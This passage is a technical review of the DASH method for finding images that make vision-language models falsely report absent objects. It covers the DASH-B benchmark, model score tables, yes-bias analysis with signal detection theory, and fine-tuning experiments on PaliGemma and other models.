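**Vision encoder.** The two Prismatic models share a language model, Vicuna, but use different vision encoders. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a later encoder trained for a similar purpose, lowers the rate from 60% to 43%. This is consistent with Hosseini and colleagues' finding that vision encoders on their own already show some of the misleading associations. However, the comparison probably favours SigLIP, because two of the three source models use CLIP and many of the images were therefore selected because they made a model with that encoder hallucinate. One of those source models, LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna, also has the same language model and type of encoder as Prismatic with CLIP.

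The three highest rates in the table all belong to models built on the language model Vicuna. The number of images found gives a cleaner comparison, because LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna and LLaVA-NeXT Mistral share a vision encoder and DASH-LLM starts with the same text queries for both. The search produced 162,400 images for Vicuna and 78,500 for Mistral. Some of this gap comes from the search itself, because each early "yes" can add as many as 50 new candidates, but the early difference must come from the models.

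### A tendency to say "yes"

None of these comparisons shows that one model recognizes objects better than another, because a model that answered "yes" to every question would have a transfer rate of 100%.

This is a realistic concern for the LLaVA family. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "yes" to more than 90% of the questions in three benchmarks where "yes" was right only about half the time. Shifting attention from the fixed text before the image to the image and the question, in the last eight of the language model's 32 layers, reduced this tendency without retraining. This suggests a cause inside the language model that has little to do with specific objects such as beads or mountains.

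The TPR on ordinary photographs partly controls for a model's tendency to output "no". Augustin and colleagues measured it on 100 validation images per object, taken from ImageNet, MSCOCO and Objects365. PaliGemma recognised the object in 81.1% of them. A model with a low transfer rate and a TPR similar to PaliGemma's is probably better at telling present objects from absent ones. If its TPR is also low, it may just output "no" more often.

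Signal detection theory offers a way to combine the two rates. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses it to score models that judge whether two pictures show the same animal. With H for the TPR and F for the false-positive rate (1 − TNR), the formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates the two cases better. A negative c means it is biased towards answering "yes".

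Suppose model A answers "yes" for 95% of pictures with the object and 60% of DASH images, and model B answers "yes" for 70% and 20%. Model A's transfer rate is three times as high, but d′ is about 1.4 for both, so they are about equally good at telling the two kinds of picture apart. They differ in c, which is −0.95 for A and 0.16 for B, meaning that A needs less evidence to answer "yes".

This would only be a rough correction for DASH, because the ordinary photographs and the DASH images come from different collections, and a model might do better on one for reasons unrelated to the object. A better test would use positive images that closely resemble the negative ones, such as a photo of a real leopard among beads.

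A general tendency can't explain all the errors, though. Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 both have fairly low rates but make different mistakes. Of the two, only Qwen2-VL-72B wrongly reported an anglerfish and an electric ray in the pictures shown, and only Llama 3.2 wrongly reported a concertina and a pipette.

### When a "yes" is correct

The detector's errors also inflate transfer rates, and matter most for the best models. Llama 3.2 answered "yes" for 10% of the images that DASH-OPT found with PaliGemma. If 5.2% of those images contain the object, and Llama 3.2 recognises it in 80% of that 5.2%, then Llama 3.2 correctly answers "yes" for 0.052 × 0.80 ≈ 4.2% of all the images. About 4 of the 10 percentage points would then not be hallucinations.

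The ambiguous images could reduce the figure further. If Llama 3.2 said "yes" to half of the 7.8%, another 3.9 points would be debatable, leaving only about 2 points of clear errors. But 80% may be too high, because the objects that OWLv2 missed are often small or unusual. At 50% recognition, correct answers would account for only 2.6 points.

The same 4 points would hardly change the result for a model with a transfer rate near 60%. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining "yes" answers will be correct or debatable, so automatic labels will become less useful for comparing them. DASH-B, the benchmark built from these finds, therefore uses only negative images that people have checked.

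## Using the finds: the DASH-B benchmark and fine-tuning

Augustin and colleagues used DASH's images to build a benchmark, DASH-B, for testing other models. They also fine-tuned PaliGemma on some of the images to see whether it would stop making the same mistakes.

### Choosing the images

To build DASH-B, Augustin and colleagues merged the images from all six searches and kept only those for which both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B also answered "yes". These two models had the lowest transfer rates, so the filter was strict, and it removed mistakes specific to the three source models.

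A "yes" from both models is also more likely to be correct, so a human check was essential. Augustin and colleagues selected 70 of the 380 objects, and two people had to agree that the object was absent from each image. This left 1,341 negatives, with 3 to 50 images per object.

For each object, they added an equal number of positive images from Flickr, after a person confirmed that the object was clearly visible. The total is 2,682 images. The figure of 2,642 in the paper's main text is an error.

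Models answer the same question that DASH uses in its search. The public repository, *DASH-B*, contains the images and an evaluation script. To test a new model, a user only has to write one function that loads it and another that returns its answers.

The filter also has drawbacks. DASH-B can't rank Qwen2-VL-72B or Llama 3.2 because, by construction, both answer "yes" to every negative. Their TNR is therefore 0, although the supplement prints 1.0. The three source models are also at a disadvantage, because each supplied images it had already got wrong. DASH-B leaves out mistakes that only one model makes, so a new model with unusual weaknesses could score well. Finding those weaknesses would require a new search.

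### Reading the scores

The main measure is accuracy over all the images. Since half of them are positive, accuracy is the average of TNR and TPR, and a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. These are some of the scores that Augustin and colleagues published in 2025, with that trivial model added for comparison:

| Model | Accuracy | TNR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.3% | 77.0% | 95.7% |
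| InternVL2.5-26B | 77.5% | 57.3% | 97.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 75.1% | 60.2% | 90.1% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 74.1% | 50.3% | 97.8% |
| Ovis2-8B | 71.4% | 44.8% | 98.0% |
| PaliGemma | 62.0% | 26.4% | 97.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 53.7% | 10.4% | 96.9% |
| Always "yes" | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna's accuracy of 53.7% might look like the result of random guessing, but the model recognises nearly every object that is present and wrongly reports nearly every object that is absent. To make such cases easier to spot, Augustin and colleagues also calculate the harmonic mean of the two rates:

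HM = 2 × TNR × TPR / (TNR + TPR)

This is 0 for a model that gives the same answer every time, and 18.7% for LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna.

Models with the same harmonic mean can still differ in how readily they answer "yes". InternVL2.5-26B and LLaVA-OneVision tie at 72.2%, but LLaVA-OneVision has the highest TNR of the open models and the lowest TPR of all 18 models on the leaderboard. Its d′, which measures how well a model separates the two kinds of image, is about 1.5, compared with about 2.2 for InternVL2.5-26B. Ovis2-8B is less accurate than LLaVA-OneVision but also has a higher d′, at about 1.9. A user who mainly wants to avoid false positives might still prefer LLaVA-OneVision.

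The models differ almost entirely in TNR, which ranges from 10.4% to 77.0%, while TPR is never below 90%. The positive images are easy because the object is always clearly visible. DASH-B is therefore mostly a test of false positives, and the positive images are included to catch models that answer "no" too often.

True negative rates (TNRs) are far lower on DASH-B than on POPE. PaliGemma 2 3B, Ovis2-8B and LLaVA-OneVision averaged 48.6% on DASH-B and 96.0% on POPE. Every negative in DASH-B had already fooled at least three models, so its TNRs don't measure how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

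Larger models were not reliably better. In the InternVL2.5 family, accuracy rose from 71.7% with 8 billion parameters to 77.5% with 26 billion, then fell to 76.2% with 38 billion and 74.1% with 78 billion. Some of these gaps are small. With 1,341 images of each kind, a score like 77.5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, and probably more because many of the images resemble each other.

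GPT-4o-mini had the best DASH-B score of the 18 models but the worst POPE accuracy, 84.2%. The POPE figure comes from another paper and may be low for reasons that have little to do with vision. When Augustin and colleagues ran POPE themselves, GPT-4o-mini gave a valid reply for only 77.5% of the images.

### Scores from 2026

More recent scores come from Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINER*, a paper on questions that contain one wrong detail. They ran five open models on DASH-B and POPE before any further training:

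| Model | DASH-B accuracy | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OmniLMM-12B | 79.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6% | 86.4% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 68.3% | 88.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 58.0% | 88.2% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 55.8% | 89.5% |

InternVL-3.5-14B has the highest POPE score in the table and the lowest DASH-B score, only 5.8 points above a model that always answers "yes". Xiao and colleagues report only accuracy for DASH-B, so we can't tell which kind of error lowered the score. If the model recognised about 97% of the objects that were present, as the larger InternVL2.5 models did, its TNR would be about 15%.

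The newer models did not beat the older ones. InternVL-3.5-8B scored lower than InternVL2.5-8B had in 2025, and the best model in the table, OmniLMM-12B, dates from 2024. However, scores from different papers may not be exactly comparable. Xiao and colleagues reported 58.0% for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which is about 4 points from both scores Augustin and colleagues measured, 53.7% for the Vicuna version and 61.7% for the Mistral version.

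As of December 2026, there seem to be no published DASH-B scores for current frontier models. The best model on the official leaderboard is still the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. The images and answers have been freely available since 2025, so a newer model's high score could partly come from training on them.

### Fine-tuning PaliGemma

Augustin and colleagues describe their fine-tuning experiment as a small proof of concept. For each object, they sampled 200 DASH images found with PaliGemma, with "no" as the correct answer, and 400 images that contained the object, with "yes" as the correct answer. They included the positive images to keep the model from learning to always answer "no".

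The training used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The matrices had rank 8, which limits how much they can change the model. Training ran for five passes through the data, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 32 images per batch.

Before sampling the negatives, Augustin and colleagues set aside one whole cluster per object for validation. They used a negative image for training only if Llama 3.2 and Qwen2-VL both answered "no", as an extra check that the object was absent. To find positives, they had Llama 3.2 write descriptions that included the object and used these to search ReLAION-5B. They kept images for which the detector's confidence was above 0.1 and Llama 3.2 answered "yes".

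The first run made PaliGemma worse at recognising objects in Objects365, where they are often small. The retrieved positives mostly showed the object prominently, which may have taught the model to expect large objects. In a second run, Augustin and colleagues replaced the positives for the Objects365 classes with images from that dataset's training set.

| Measure | Before | Retrieved positives | With Objects365 positives |
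|---|---|---|---|
| "No" on held-out clusters | 0.0% | 77.7% | 57.6% |
| TPR, average of three datasets | 81.1% | 76.0% | 85.1% |
| TPR, ImageNet | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| TPR, MSCOCO | 84.0% | 80.4% | 88.8% |
| TPR, Objects365 | 69.0% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| AMBER, object existence | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| R-Bench | 79.9% | 81.0% | 80.2% |
| POPE | 87.2% | Not reported | 86.4% |
| TextVQA | 57.6% | 56.2% | 56.5% |
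| VQAv2 | 83.1% | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| MSCOCO captions (CIDEr) | 124.5 | 123.2 | 121.3 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 77.4 | 77.5 | 77.1 |

AMBER and R-Bench are other hallucination benchmarks, TextVQA and VQAv2 test general question answering, and CIDEr scores captions by their similarity to human ones.

The rise from 0% to 77.7% on the held-out clusters is large, but the starting point exaggerates it. PaliGemma began at 0% because DASH had selected only images that it got wrong, so almost any change to the model would have raised the figure. Rewording the question, without any training, made PaliGemma answer "no" for about 31% of its DASH-OPT images. The test is also fairly easy, because the objects in the held-out clusters also appear in the training data, and two clusters for one object can look alike. For example, a held-out cluster of mountains for "ptarmigan" might closely resemble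 one in the training set. Holding out whole objects would have shown whether the improvement extends to objects the model was not trained on.

The two runs differ mainly in how readily the model answers "yes". Combining the "no" rate on held-out clusters with the average TPR gives a d′ of about 1.5 for the first run and 1.2 for the second, so the first is slightly better at separating images that contain the object from those that don't. The second run recognises more real objects but also produces many more false positives. Its TPR also rose for ImageNet and MSCOCO, whose positives had not changed, which suggests a general shift towards "yes".

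The side effects were small. Both runs improved results on AMBER and R-Bench and slightly reduced the question-answering scores. The second run lost 0.8 points on POPE, but this drop is hard to interpret because Neuhaus and Hein found label errors in that benchmark. Augustin and colleagues expected some loss on other tasks because they trained the model on a single kind of question. They recommend mixing DASH images into a broader training programme.

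### The gain on DASH-B

The main result is that the second run raised PaliGemma's accuracy on DASH-B by 11.6 points, from 56.4% to 68.0%. But the benchmark table lists PaliGemma at 62.0% before fine-tuning, which would make the gain 6 points.

| PaliGemma on DASH-B | Accuracy | TNR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in the benchmark table | 62.0% | 26.4% | 97.7% |
| Before, in the fine-tuning table | 56.4% | 26.4% | 86.4% |
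| After fine-tuning | 68.0% | 45.9% | 90.0% |

The two baselines have the same TNR and differ only in the TPR. Fine-tuning made the model slightly better at recognising objects that are present if the baseline TPR is 86.4%, but noticeably worse if it is 97.7%. Augustin and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they may have changed the positive images between the two measurements. If the fine-tuned model's score also comes from the earlier set, the gain of 11.6 points is a fair comparison, but it applies to a different version of the benchmark.

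The rise in TNR from 26.4% to 45.9% is the more reliable result because it doesn't depend on the positive images. However, the fine-tuned model still answers "yes" for more than half of the negative images.

The model had not trained on any of these negatives, because both filter models had to output "no" for a training image and "yes" for a benchmark image. The training and benchmark sets can still contain similar images of the same objects, since Augustin and colleagues did not separate them by cluster.

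A more serious gap is that Augustin and colleagues report no run in which they replaced the 200 DASH images per object with random photographs that lack the object. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from DASH's images and how much from practice at answering this particular question. Practice could matter quite a lot, because PaliGemma already made far fewer of these mistakes when the question used the wording from its original training.

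Yazdan Parast and colleagues ran a similar small experiment with the synthetic images from GHOST. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on a mix of positives and negatives, as in DASH, but generated the positives too, so that the model couldn't learn to answer "no" whenever an image looked synthetic. The POPE score rose from 88.7 to 93.2, and the captioning score fell from 72.8 to 71.5. They did not test the model on DASH-B. Both GHOST's images and POPE are based on MSCOCO photographs, so the POPE gain may not carry over to the more varied images in DASH-B.

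### Training on altered questions

FINER-Tuning, the training method from the FINER paper, reduces false positives without DASH images. It leaves each image unchanged and changes a detail in the question.

Xiao and colleagues developed it after finding that models make more mistakes as questions become more detailed. On one set of images, InternVL-3.5-14B correctly answered "no" to about 80% of questions about a single absent object. When the question described several things and only one detail was wrong, its accuracy fell to about 20%.

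To make the training data, a language model takes a phrase from a detailed image caption, such as "car with chrome bumper", and changes one part, giving "car with yellow bumper". Both versions become questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The VLM then learns to prefer the correct answers through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this loss:

L = −log σ(β(Δ − Δ_ref))

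Here Δ is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, and Δ_ref is the same difference for a frozen copy of the original model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as Δ increases relative to Δ_ref.

FINER-Tuning improved three of the four models on DASH-B:

| Model | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 68.3% | 74.5% | +6.2 |
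| InternVL-3.5-14B | 55.8% | 61.3% | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6% | 76.6% | +2.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 58.0% | 57.4% | −0.6 |

All four models also improved slightly on average across six general benchmarks, whereas PaliGemma got slightly worse at general question answering after training on DASH images. But the base models and training methods differed, so these results don't show which kind of data works better. Without the TNR and TPR, it is also unclear whether FINER-Tuning made the models better at telling present objects from absent ones or only more likely to answer "no".

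Xiao and colleagues also trained InternVL-3.5-8B on negative questions alone, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model only on correct answers. Its accuracy on RePOPE, the corrected version of POPE, fell from 91.5% to 69.1%. With positive questions included, it was 92.2%, which supports the decision to include them when fine-tuning on DASH images. With DPO, the model reached 93.1% with or without positive questions.

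Other training against hallucinations does not necessarily help on DASH-B. RLAIF-V trains a model on feedback from another AI model. It raised OmniLMM-12B's score on HaloQuest, a test with free-form answers, from 39.9 to 62.4, but lowered the model's accuracy on DASH-B from 79.0% to 76.3%.
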